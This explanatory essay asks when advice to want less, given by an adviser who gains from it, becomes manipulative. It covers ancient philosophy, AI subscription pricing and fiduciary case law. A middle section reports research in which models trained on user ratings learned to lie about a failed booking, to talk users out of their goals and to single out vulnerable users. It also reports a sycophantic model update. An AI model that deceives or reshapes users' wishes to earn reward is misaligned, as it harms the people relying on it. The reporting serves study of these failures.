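# Advice to want less from an adviser who gains by it: when a conflict of interest makes it manipulative

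## The same advice from two advisers

Advice to want less is advice to give up or lower a desire instead of trying to satisfy it. Ancient philosophers gave it about money and honours, and doctors, relatives and friends still give it about careers, houses and much else. People who take it usually ask less of others, such as an employer, a landlord or a company that sells to them. The adviser may therefore gain when the advice is followed, and the person hearing it has to decide how to take that gain into account. The same problem arises with AI assistants, because the company that pays for what users ask for may also supply the system that advises them on how much to ask.

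In an invented case, a woman uses an AI assistant for long research tasks that each produce a written report. She wants twelve of these a month and is always dissatisfied. She talks it over with an independent counsellor, whose fee is the same whatever she decides. The counsellor tells her, "You would be happier wanting two." A week later she brings the same complaint to the assistant, which replies in the same words. The company behind the assistant gains if she agrees, because she pays a flat monthly price and every task costs the company money to run.

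Many people would take the counsellor's remark as advice and call the assistant's manipulative. They may be right about the assistant. But the counsellor and the assistant used the same words about the same woman, so the difference must lie in something other than what they said.

### Why the advice can be good whoever gives it

The classic statement of the advice comes from Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC. The Roman Stoic Seneca reports it in Letter 21 of *Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65*. Epicurus wrote to Idomeneus, a powerful minister of state, about how to make a man called Pythocles rich: "do not add to his store of money, but subtract from his desires." The ancient anthologist Stobaeus reports that Epicurus gave much the same answer when asked how to become rich. *Epicurus Fragment 135 Usener* (2014), on the classics blog Laudator Temporis Acti, translates the answer as saying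 that a man becomes rich by "cutting away most of his wants", not by adding to his possessions.

The remark relies on the fact that how satisfied people feel depends partly on the gap between what they get and their aspiration level, the result they need in order to feel satisfied. Suppose the woman gets five usable reports in a month and her aspiration level is twelve. She is seven short. Seven more usable reports would close the gap. Lowering her aspiration level to two would also close it, with three reports to spare. This is true whoever suggests it, so if the counsellor's sentence is true of her, the assistant's is too.

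The advice may be wrong for her. Subtracting from her desires addresses only how satisfied she feels, and she may need the reports for something. In Letter 16, Seneca suggests asking whether the thing sought "can stop at any definite point", because natural desires have a limit and desires that spring from false opinion have none. If she needs twelve reports for twelve pieces of work she has promised, her desire stops at twelve, and cutting it to two would leave ten promises unkept. If she would want twenty as soon as she had twelve, more reports will not satisfy her, and the advice looks much better. According to Letter 18, Epicurus set aside periods of very meagre eating to see whether he fell short of full happiness, by how much, and whether the missing amount was worth the effort of getting it. She could try the same experiment by making do with two reports for a month.

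Modern psychology gives the advice limited support. Riddell and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment*, pooled 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies of how people adjust their goals when they run into difficulty. People who let goals go reported less stress (a correlation of −0.25, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one), less anxiety (−0.21) and less depression (−0.14). They did not report reliably higher wellbeing, which includes life satisfaction, and they reported somewhat more impairment, meaning physical and social troubles such as burnout (0.16, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero). Taking up a new goal was associated with higher wellbeing (about 0.26). The researchers count scaling a goal back to a smaller version as taking up a new goal, so "want two" involves both kinds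 of adjustment, since she lets go of ten reports and commits to two that she can probably have.

These correlations are modest, and the researchers rate the evidence as low to moderate. Only about 36 per cent of the studies followed people over time or ran experiments. Most of the measurements of letting go came from a questionnaire about people's capacity to adjust their goals, which does not directly show what happens when someone drops a particular goal on another person's advice. The theory also concerns goals that have become unattainable or too demanding, so it applies less directly to the woman if she could get her twelve reports from another provider at a price she can afford. Still, the findings show that advice to want less can do a person some good, and that its value depends on her goal and what she replaces it with.

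When Lucilius, the friend who received these letters, asks in Letter 14 who wrote a maxim, Seneca answers, "what difference does it make who spoke the words?" Seneca was a Stoic who borrowed from a rival school, and in Letter 21 he calls Epicurus's sayings "public property". Yet in Letter 20 he admits that the speaker does make a difference to him. He listens "in a different spirit" to the philosopher Demetrius after seeing him lie down without even a cloak to cover him, because Demetrius lives by what he teaches. Seneca adds that sleeping on a hard bed proves little if the man had no choice.

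The two attitudes are compatible. Who gives the advice doesn't affect whether it is true, but it can greatly affect how much reason the hearer has to believe it, especially when the adviser offers no reasons. "You would be happier wanting two" only predicts the woman's future state of mind. If either adviser had pointed out that she opens only two of the reports she receives, she could check that for herself, and it wouldn't matter who had said it. With only the prediction, she has to rely on the adviser's judgement and good faith. Demetrius lost by his own advice, whereas the company saves money by its assistant's.

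William Paley, Archdeacon of Carlisle, was in something like the company's position when he addressed a twopenny pamphlet, *Reasons for Contentment*, to "the labouring part of the British public" in 1792. He told labourers that regular work spares them the boredom of the rich, that frugality is itself a pleasure, and that only those who have tired themselves can enjoy rest. He concluded that it was best for each man to remain in his own condition, apart from the gradual improvement that hard work brings. He wrote openly that if a public disturbance jumbled the ranks of society together, it was "evident what the rich would lose", and he added that he could not have earned his own living by labour. A reply, *A letter to William Paley, M. A. Archdeacon of Carlisle*, came out in London in 1793 under the name of "a poor labourer".

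Paley's position is a good reason to read him warily, but readers still have to judge each claim in the pamphlet separately. His position doesn't refute his remark about rest, which is probably true. Nor does it support his claim that labourers should stay where they are, which needs a much better argument than he gives.

### The terms

A man is saving for a larger car. A friend who tells him that his old one suits him perfectly well is advising him to want less. If she instead tells him where to find a larger car at a lower price, she is helping him satisfy the desire, even though he ends up spending less.

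A stake is anything the adviser, or whoever controls the adviser, gains or loses depending on whether the person follows the advice. A landlord who tells a tenant that she does not really need a new kitchen has a stake, because he saves the price of the kitchen if she agrees. The definition includes whoever controls the adviser because a shop assistant on a fixed wage, for example, may gain nothing from advice that earns the shop's owner a great deal. An AI assistant is in a similar position, because the company that controls it gets any saving from its advice. A stake does not have to be money. A father who would miss his son if he moved away also has a stake when he tells him that he would be happier at the university nearby.

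A conflict of interest exists when a stake could pull an adviser away from the interests of the person advised, whether or not it does. A teacher who marks her own daughter's exam has one even if she marks it fairly. The standard account in medicine, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, treats a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk to professional judgement. On that account, identifying a conflict is a judgement about the situation, not the person. Most outside interests are also legitimate in themselves on that account, but small gifts may sway a decision, and the person swayed may not notice. Some stakes create little or no conflict. A running coach who earns a bonus if her client finishes a marathon in good health has a stake in her training advice, but the bonus gives her a reason to advise him well.

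Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually consider wrong, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with Irving, who has tried and failed to give Tonya good reasons for doing what he wants. It then lists ten things he might try next, including making her feel guilty, nagging her, exaggerating the advantages of his plan and leading her to doubt her own judgement. Someone who wants the woman to ask for fewer reports could likewise persuade, coerce or manipulate her. Showing her that she never opens most of them would be rational persuasion, and threatening to close her account unless she cuts down would be coercion. Trying to shame her into asking for less, by telling her that serious researchers are embarrassed to need so much help, would be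 manipulation as most people understand the word.

A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act loyally for another person who depends on them, such as a solicitor or a trustee looking after a child's inheritance. The UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) describes this duty as "single-minded loyalty", to the exclusion of the fiduciary's own interests. The case concerned car dealers who arranged finance for their customers and took commission from the lenders, often without telling the customers. The court held that the dealers were not fiduciaries, because any onlooker could see that they were sellers pursuing a profitable sale.

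### Four questions in one complaint

The complaint that the assistant's remark was manipulative because the company gains by it combines four questions: whether the advice is right, whether the stake shaped it, whether the adviser manipulated the woman, and whether anyone broke a duty to her. These need to be separated, as Seneca did with motions in the Roman Senate. In Letter 21 he writes that when he approved only part of another senator's motion, he would ask the man to divide it and then vote for that part.

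Whether the advice is right depends on facts about her that aren't in the company's accounts: what the reports are for, what she would do with the time or money she saved, and whether her wish for more would ever end.

Whether an adviser's stake shaped the advice is a question about how the adviser came to give it, and the answer doesn't settle whether the advice is sound. A dentist who earns a fee for each filling may recommend one because of the fee, even if the tooth does need filling. A counsellor with nothing to gain can still be mistaken.

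Manipulation concerns how words influence the person who hears them. An adviser with no stake can shame or frighten someone into wanting less, perhaps out of sincere concern for her, while an adviser with a large stake can declare it, give the reasons and leave the choice to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates the question of what makes an influence manipulative from the question of whether, and why, it is wrong.

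Whether an adviser has breached a duty depends on their relationship with the person they advise. The UK Supreme Court explains that fiduciaries must not profit from their position, or put themselves in a position where their interests conflict with their duty, unless the person they serve gives fully informed consent. A trustee who takes a secret profit can break that duty even if the advice is excellent and clear. A salesman who talks a customer into a poor choice may not have owed her that duty, though he may well have broken some other rule.

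People accused of a conflict of interest often respond by defending their motives or their advice. The National Academies discuss both replies from doctors and researchers. Some say they would never let money influence them, and others say critics should judge the decision and leave the finances alone. Even if the stake didn't shape the advice and the advice is right, the conflict exists, because it consists in the adviser's circumstances. The people who depend on the advice are also badly placed to check either defense, since outsiders can seldom establish a professional's motives and patients often cannot assess the treatment. Critics make the opposite mistake when they infer from a stake that the advice must be bad or the adviser dishonest.

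It is practical to ask first what the adviser gains and what the adviser owes, because prices, contracts and the law can establish much of both before anyone has to guess at motives. The third question is how much weight the advice deserves, and the fourth is whether the adviser's stake shaped it in a way that makes it manipulative. The fourth is the hardest to observe from outside and needs its own tests.

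## Working out what the adviser gains

Working out an adviser's stake starts with identifying everyone who could gain and how money, or anything else of value, would reach them. Each one's stake is the difference between what they would have if the person followed the advice and what they would have if she ignored it. The company behind the woman's assistant receives her monthly payment whether or not she takes the assistant's advice, so the payment isn't part of the company's stake.

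Several parties may have a stake in one adviser, and the same advice can benefit one and hurt another. Suppose the woman reaches the assistant through a small firm's app. The firm charges her a flat price and pays a larger AI company $3 for every task. If she drops ten tasks, the app firm saves $30 and the AI company loses that revenue, so it matters which of them wrote the assistant's instructions. The counsellor's incentives need checking too. Her fee doesn't depend on what the woman decides, but a contented client may stop booking sessions, in which case the counsellor's advice loses her a little income.

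Some gains come from giving the advice, whether or not anyone follows it. A company whose assistant tells people to rest may look caring even to those who keep working. Looking caring may be a motive for giving the advice, but it gives the company no reason to prefer that people stop working.

### The price of ten fewer reports

A flat-fee provider receives the same payment however much the customer uses. Say the woman pays $20 a month and each task costs the company $2 to run. At her current twelve tasks a month, the company spends $24 and loses $4 on her. If she takes the advice and runs only two, it spends $4 and keeps $16, which leaves it $20 a month better off. This gain equals her subscription only by coincidence. It is the cost of the ten tasks she no longer runs, and would be the same if she paid $200 a month.

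A metered provider charges for each use. If it charges $3 a task and makes $1 on each, it makes $12 a month from a user who runs twelve tasks and $2 from a user who runs two. Under this pricing, telling the first user "You would be happier wanting two" costs the company $10 a month if the user follows the advice.

Many plans mix the two. Suppose $20 covers the first eight tasks and she pays $3 for each one after that. Twelve tasks then bring in $32 and cost $24 to run.

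| What she pays | Profit at 12 tasks | Profit at 8 tasks | Profit at 2 tasks | Company's stake in "want two" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 a month, no limit | −$4 | $4 | $16 | gains $20 |
| $3 a task | $12 | $8 | $2 | loses $10 |
| $20 for eight tasks, then $3 each | $8 | $4 | $16 | gains $8 |

On the mixed plan, the company loses $4 if its assistant persuades her to want eight reports and gains $8 if it persuades her to want two. At six reports it would make the same $8 as at twelve, so it gains only from advice that takes her below six. Whether a company that charges a flat fee "with limits" gains or loses from advice to want less therefore depends on how much the customer wants before the advice and how much she would want after it.

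The company's gain also depends on what she does next. A customer who wants only two reports may notice that she is paying $10 for each and cancel. If she is on the unlimited plan, the company would then earn nothing from her instead of losing $4, so the advice would be worth $4 to it, not $20. If the company also sells a larger plan, it might do better by letting her keep wanting twelve until she upgrades.

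An outsider will find the $2 figure the hardest to establish. The relevant cost is that of one more task, which may be far from the average cost. If the company has already paid for machines that would otherwise stand idle, her ten dropped tasks save it almost nothing. If it is short of machines and can sell the freed time to metered customers at $3 a task, dropping the same ten tasks brings in $30. The flat-fee company's stake could therefore range from about zero to $30 a month, even though nothing about her or her plan has changed.

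### How AI companies charged in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has sold the same models on both terms at once. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, subscribers on its Max and Ultra plans can use up to half their weekly usage limit on its Fable models at no extra cost, while subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan pay for Fable with usage credits from the start. If Claude persuades a Max subscriber to run fewer Fable tasks within her limit, Anthropic saves computing power, but if it persuades a Pro subscriber to run fewer, Anthropic sells fewer credits. A Max subscriber who has used up her allowance can continue on credits, an arrangement similar to the mixed plan in the table.

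Anyone judging advice from the summer of 2026 would need to know Anthropic's terms on the day it was given, because they changed several times that year. In April, Anthropic stopped covering outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, which can run around the clock, under its flat-rate subscriptions and told users of those tools to pay by use (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026). In May it brought the tools back to paid plans but gave them a separate monthly credit (Axios, *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*, 2026). In July it planned to charge every subscriber extra for Fable 5, including people already paying $100 or $200 a month (Standard-Examiner, *Claude's new pricing could change how we pay for AI*). Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, recorded that Max plans would instead include the model from 20 July, and attributed the reversal to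 competition from rival models.

Heavy users of flat-rate plans can cost a company a great deal. When Anthropic introduced weekly limits in 2025, it cited one user who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan", as quoted in Al-Sibai's *Anthropic Users Melt Down After Company Institutes New Rate Limits*. Anthropic may have valued that usage at its list prices, in which case running it cost less than that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company's own $200 plan was unprofitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches $200 'Max Plan' for power users*. Usage limits reduce what a company gains by advising customers to use less, because they stop the most expensive use whether or not customers take anyone's advice.

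Company accounts don't show what a single task costs. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* gives Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 as $8.95 billion, or 55 per cent of revenue. Because Anthropic also needs computing to develop new models, this doesn't mean that a $20 subscriber costs $11 to serve. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* adds that many of the company's supply agreements require payment regardless of usage, which suggests that a dropped task may sometimes save very little. But Axios described the company in May as struggling to secure enough computing, and in that situation a dropped task frees computing it can sell.

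Daily Sabah reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay per use, and The Indian Express estimates that a group of customers who had spent $100 a year earlier was now spending about $900. The company therefore has much more to gain from customers who want more than from customers who want less. The woman on a flat plan may still be right about her own case, but her suspicion doesn't apply to most of the company's income.

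With business customers, the employer also has a stake because it pays for the AI. Axios noted that ServiceNow and Uber had already used up their AI budgets for the year. If a manager at such a firm tells staff to be content with fewer AI tasks, the firm saves money and the AI company loses revenue.

A company that sells advertising usually gains when people want more. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced that the company would test advertisements beneath answers when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. By October it was extending them to 89 countries, on its Free and low-cost Go plans only, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* put the business at $1 billion a year, based on the rate OpenAI reported in August.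 Someone who keeps asking about running shoes gives the company more chances to show an advertisement than someone who has decided that her old pair will do. But a free user who asks fifty questions about Latin grammar uses computing and probably attracts few advertisers, so the company might benefit if she asked fewer.

OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not optimize for time spent. These are commitments about how it will behave while it still has a stake, and they need checking in practice. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that when instructions encouraged it, 18 of 23 models usually recommended a sponsored flight that cost nearly twice as much. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues against advertisements because they create a reason to maximize how long people spend and how often they return, although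 the most useful conversation may be a short one. The argument is sound, but it comes from a competitor that sells subscriptions. The piece also claims that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer", shortly after naming paid subscriptions and business contracts as the company's income. A company without advertisements still has the stakes that come with charging a flat fee or charging by use.

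In the spring of 2026, Claude was telling users to stop and go to bed, sometimes at half past eight in the morning, and some users on Reddit suspected that Anthropic wanted to save computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, judged this unlikely, because Claude isn't told how much a user has used and the company had just arranged to get more computing capacity. An Anthropic employee called the behavior a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix. Anthropic did stand to gain from some of the people who got the message. A flat-fee subscriber who gives up on a task that night saves it some computing, but one who finishes the next morning saves it little, and a metered customer who gives up costs it a sale. The article's explanations bear on the separate question of whether that gain had anything to do with the message.

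### What an AI system could gain for itself

All these gains go to companies. An AI system might itself gain too. It could earn a higher reward in training, keep more resources for its other goals, or have a welfare of its own that the advice improves.

Reward is the best understood of these. In training, a developer's program scores the system's responses and adjusts the system to make high-scoring responses more likely. The system can't spend the score like a wage, and it may receive no score for its conversation with the woman, but it brings to that conversation whatever habits earned high scores during training.

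Suppose the developer wants satisfied users and sets

reward = outcome − aspiration level.

The woman's reports score 6 for quality and her aspiration level is 9, so the system scores −3. If it improves the reports to 7, it scores −2. If it leaves them at 6 and talks her aspiration level down to 5, it scores +1. The system gains one point from better work and four from persuasion, and persuasion may well be easier. Training on this score would tend to produce a system that tells people to want less, without anyone at the company intending it.

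But whether the woman wants 9 or would settle for 5, she prefers reports worth 7 to reports worth 6, so she would want the assistant to do the same thing in either case. Persuasion scores higher only because the score measures the result against the aspiration level she ends up with.

The remedy is to keep measuring against the 9 she started with. If the system talks her down to 5 and leaves the reports alone, it scores 6 − 9 = −3, the same as before, so in this example it has no incentive to lower her aspiration level. If it improves the reports, it still gets its extra point.

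It is not always this simple. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem mathematically. It writes θ for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and gives each state its own reward function R_θ, which scores the system's actions as the person would in that state. If the system can change θ, the developer has to decide which state's scores to add up. "Real-time reward" adds up R_θt, using the person's state at each step t. "Initial reward" uses R_θ0, the function for the person's starting state, throughout. Measuring the woman's reports against her original 9 is an example of initial reward.

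Their example for real-time reward is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first piece of conspiracy material at −100, but it changes him, and he scores every later piece at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximizes real-time reward will always convert him, although the original Bob would never have wanted it.

Initial reward takes away the direct incentive to do this, but Carroll and colleagues found two problems with it. First, it can lock people into their starting preferences. If the woman discovers for good reasons of her own that two reports are plenty, a system tied to her original wishes will go on pursuing them. Second, the incentive to influence people can return indirectly. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system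 that kept serving his original ambition would push him into that life and so change his preferences anyway. Similarly, if wanting less led the woman to write simpler requests, and this raised the quality of her reports from 6 to 7, talking her down would raise the score against the original 9 from −3 to −2, so the system would again have a reason to do it. Scoring against the original level removes the incentive only where lowering what the person wants has no effect on the outcome.

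Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose scores to count. Every one either left room for undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many settings the best policy was to do nothing. Their most careful proposal allows influence only if every state of mind the person could reach would score the result at least as highly as having no active system. These results come from small invented cases in which the preferences are already known, so they prove that such failures can occur but don't show how often a real assistant would fail.

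Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for the behavior in actual training. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. Users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings. The model learned to lie that the booking had gone through, and sometimes it instead cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in that weather. It couldn't improve the outcome by repairing the tool, but it could still try to change what the user wanted.

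The researchers then had a second model screen out harmful conversations before each round of training. The lying stopped, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking. This is the most troubling result for anyone advised to want less. A false booking confirmation is plainly wrong, but a filter that looks for harm can easily let through a question about the weather, since a sensible friend might ask the same thing.

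In a different setting, where users talked to the model as if to a therapist, only 2 per cent of them rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest. When the researchers had such a model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. They warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But the finding means that an assistant's stated concern for the user is weak evidence about what training rewarded.

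The users in these experiments were other language models, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this simulated feedback does not represent real people in every setting. They found similar behavior in larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters, though these are still small by 2026 standards. Some evidence from real users came a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal.

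The GPT-4o episode supports the claim that training on ratings can distort a model that millions of people use. It is weaker evidence for the worry that a model might lead people to want less, since this model pleased people by endorsing what they already wanted. Later writing has mostly extended that worry by argument. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which studied models competing for simulated audiences, suggests that optimized output could in time shape a society's preferences, but it leaves training on real human feedback for future work. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually turns its own objectives into its users' wishes.

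What a company gains from advice can differ from what its system is rewarded for. A flat-fee provider saves money when the woman drops ten tasks, but if it trained the assistant only on her ratings, that saving was not part of the assistant's reward. If it also deducted points for computing used, the assistant was rewarded for the saving too and had two incentives to persuade her to want less. An outsider would need to know what the reward included to tell which of these happened.

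The second sense of gain concerns resources. An AI agent might have 100 hours of computing a month to divide among several jobs, with each of the woman's reports taking five hours. If she wants two reports instead of twelve, the agent has 50 more hours for everything else. It gains by this only if it has goals that the extra hours would serve. Those might be ordinary goals, such as finishing other people's work in the same queue, or goals that it acquired in training and nobody chose. An assistant that handles one conversation at a time and keeps nothing from it doesn't gain in this way, because the hours it saves go back to the company.

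Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an AI system has welfare. If it does, nobody can currently say whether having fewer tasks would make it better or worse off, or by how much. Someone assessing the assistant's advice can note this possible stake as unknown and focus on the gains that can be estimated.

### Hypocrisy and the contented workforce

People often accuse advisers of hypocrisy when they suspect them of having a stake in their advice, and Seneca is the standard example. He praised poverty while being one of the richest men in Rome. The historian Tacitus records that Seneca's enemy Suillius asked what philosophy had taught him to amass three hundred million sesterces in four years of friendship with the emperor. In *On the Happy Life*, Seneca sets out the charges a critic might bring against a philosopher who lives well, including that his wife wears expensive earrings.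 He answers that he is not yet wise and is speaking about virtue, not himself. He says that people had made the same complaint about Plato, Epicurus and Zeno, and adds that a philosopher may own great wealth if he came by it honestly and could lose it calmly.

Whether or not that clears Seneca, the charge is that he didn't follow his own advice, which is different from having a stake in it. His stake depends on what he would gain if other people followed the advice, and he had little to gain. If his brother Gallio had given up a villa, Seneca would have been no richer. Suillius also accused him of draining Italy and the provinces by lending at interest, and a moneylender generally loses when people stop wanting things they have to borrow for. Like Paley, Seneca had a rich man's interest in the poor staying calm, but advising Gallio didn't serve that interest because Gallio wasn't poor.

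The reverse case is just as common. A landlord who tells his tenant that she doesn't need a new kitchen may have cooked in a worse one than hers for thirty years. He isn't being hypocritical, but he still saves the price of a kitchen if she takes his advice.

An employer's stake in teaching staff to be content is fairly easy to calculate. Suppose a firm pays a trainer $5,000 for a course on being satisfied with what one has. Without the course, twenty employees would have asked for a raise of $1,000 a year and got it. If the course persuades all twenty that they have enough, the firm saves $20,000 a year. The trainer's fee isn't part of the stake, because the firm pays it even if everyone ignores him. The trainer may believe every word and gain nothing when employees forgo raises, but the firm chose him and the subject, so its gain counts. The stake varies with the topic. A session on wanting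 a smaller house does little for the firm unless people with smaller mortgages accept lower pay.

None of this makes the firm a fiduciary, because it openly bargains with its employees over wages. A solicitor advising an employee on the same raise would be a fiduciary, even if he gained only a few dollars by talking her out of it.

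## Establishing what the adviser owes: loyalty and undue influence

A solicitor who advises an employee about a raise owes her a duty of loyalty, but the employer who bargains with her over it does not. This duty comes from equity, a body of principles that the English Court of Chancery developed and that courts in the United States and elsewhere inherited. Equity also includes the doctrine of undue influence, which lets a person undo a gift or contract obtained through such influence and can apply to an adviser who never undertook to be loyal.

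Loyalty is different from competence. *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule* (Wilde, 2025) quotes a well-known judgment in which Lord Justice Millett wrote that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best" for his master has not broken a fiduciary duty. If the solicitor misjudges the employee's chances, she may be able to sue him for negligence, but not for disloyalty.

### The market lease and the textile shares

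A fiduciary must not act under a conflict of interest (the no-conflict rule) or profit from the position (the no-profit rule). The principal, the person whom the fiduciary serves, can lift either ban by giving fully informed consent.

In 1854 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the no-conflict rule to a dispute over railway equipment. The Aberdeen Railway Company had ordered iron chairs, the brackets that hold rails in place, from a firm in which the chairman of its directors was a partner. He had a duty to the company to buy them as cheaply as possible, but he would gain from a high price through his share in the firm. The court refused to let the firm enforce the contract, without asking whether the price was fair.

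Lawyers usually trace the no-profit rule to Keech v Sandford (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. Before the lease ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child, and the landlord refused. The trustee then took the new lease for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, did not accuse him of fraud and admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". He still ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child and hand over the profits.

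King thought the consequences of any other rule were too obvious to spell out. Lord Leggatt, one of the UK Supreme Court judges who discussed the case in 2025, explained that a trustee who could take the lease after a refusal might engineer the refusal, or might not try very hard to get the lease renewed. The trustee could profit only if the child went without the lease, and an adviser who gains when someone wants less is in much the same position.

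In Boardman v Phipps, decided in November 1966 and reported in 1967, the House of Lords considered the rule in a case with more sympathetic defendants. A family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in Lester & Harris, a struggling textile company. Thomas Boardman was the trust's solicitor. In December 1956 he and Tom Phipps, one of the beneficiaries, attended the company's annual meeting on the trust's behalf and found the directors hostile. Boardman concluded that the only remedy was to buy control of the company.

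One trustee, the founder's widow, was over eighty and senile. Another, an accountant called Fox, testified that he would not have let the trust buy the shares "under any circumstances". Boardman and Tom Phipps therefore decided to buy them with their own money. According to Viscount Dilhorne's speech in the House of Lords in *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), Boardman wrote to the third trustee, the founder's daughter, that making such an offer "is not a matter which Trustees should properly do" and that he and Tom would make it personally.

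In that letter, the trust's adviser told a trustee that the trust should not want something the adviser was about to acquire for himself. The advice agreed with what Fox had already decided, and the purchase benefited everyone. The two men reorganized the company and released some of its capital. According to one account of *Boardman v Phipps*, the trust gained £47,000 and the two men gained £75,000. Tom's brother John, who was entitled to five eighteenths of the trust's estate, then sued for the same fraction of their profit, about £20,800 on those figures.

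He won, by three votes to two. The two men had acted honestly, the trust had lost nothing and gained a good deal, and the profit came from their own money and effort. Wilde explains that the case confirmed that none of these facts is a defense. But the judges let the two men keep a generous payment for their work and skill, which lawyers call an equitable allowance.

The fully informed consent of all the beneficiaries would have protected them completely, but they had not obtained it, although they had been fairly open and Fox was "only too glad" to see friendly buyers. The judges in Boardman followed the House of Lords' decision in *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942). In that case, a cinema company could not afford all the shares in its own subsidiary, so its directors and its solicitor bought some themselves and sold them at a profit. The directors had to give up their profits, but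 the solicitor kept his because he had bought at the directors' request and with their knowledge.

For consent to be valid, the fiduciary must disclose every material fact, and the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that partial disclosure is not enough. The employee's solicitor could not rely on her consent if he had told her only that he "may have an interest" in her decision. He would also have to tell her what the interest was and how much it was worth.

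### "I would have made it anyway"

A fiduciary caught with an unauthorized profit may argue that he would have made it even if he had behaved properly. The defendants in *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025) asked the UK Supreme Court to accept that argument. They had held senior positions in a business that was recovering assets for the family of a dead Georgian billionaire. They fell out with the business, disparaged it to the family, resigned, and took over the work, using confidential information from their old jobs. The trial judge ordered them to pay $134 million, which was their net profit of about $179 million less 25 per cent for their work and skill.

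The defendants argued that they could have resigned before doing anything disloyal and still have won the work, so the breach had not caused the profit and they should keep all of it. Alternatively, they argued that they should keep about $90 million, because the trial judge had found that the two sides would most likely have agreed to share the profits equally if nobody had behaved badly. That was roughly twice what the allowance gave them.

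All seven judges rejected both arguments. Lord Briggs, who wrote for the majority, said that a court asks whether the profit in fact came to a significant extent from property, information or some other advantage that the fiduciary had because of his position. Suppose a solicitor talks a client out of buying a field and then buys it himself. The court would ask whether he learned of the field from her file, and would disregard arguments that he might have seen it advertised the following week or that she would have let him have it if he had asked.

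The other three judges reached the same result for different reasons. Lord Leggatt thought that the law already required the breach to have caused the profit, and that it had done so here. To test causation, he asked what would have happened if the defendants had changed their conduct only as much as loyalty required. They would still have resigned, but would not have pursued the work, and so would have earned nothing from it. Lord Burrows saw good reasons for ignoring profits that a fiduciary might have made lawfully. Lady Rose thought that any change was a matter for Parliament.

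Wilde argues that the majority failed to separate a weak defense from a stronger one. The weak defense is that the fiduciary could have made the money lawfully, and the court was right to ignore it because he never chose to do so. The stronger one, the claim to half the profit, rested on a judge's finding about what would probably have happened, and courts make such findings every day when they assess compensation. His criticism has some force, but *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, gives a good practical reason for the majority's approach, which is that it encourages fiduciaries to ask for consent. A fiduciary who can prove later that his principal would have agreed has less reason to ask her beforehand, when she could still say no or bargain for a share.

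The court in Rukhadze rejected the claim "I would have made the money anyway," which is about profits rather than advice. In cases about bribes, English courts have also rejected the claim "I would have given the same advice anyway." In Shipway v Broadwood (1899), a man agreed to buy a pair of horses if a vet passed them as sound, and the seller secretly promised the vet money. The Court of Appeal would not consider whether the money had affected the vet's opinion, which Lord Justice Chitty thought "almost impossible" to find out.

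The following year the same court dealt with a cigar merchant who had paid a customer's buyers a secret commission of 2.5 per cent on purchases worth £28,000. The jury found that the prices were not excessive and awarded the customer a farthing. The Court of Appeal increased this to £700, the full amount the buyers had received. Lord Justice Romer, one of the judges, stated the rule that a court will presume the bribe influenced the agent and will hear no evidence to the contrary. Courts apply this rule because a fiduciary should never give anyone cause to ask whether he was influenced, not because they know what the buyers were thinking.

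### Who has undertaken to be loyal

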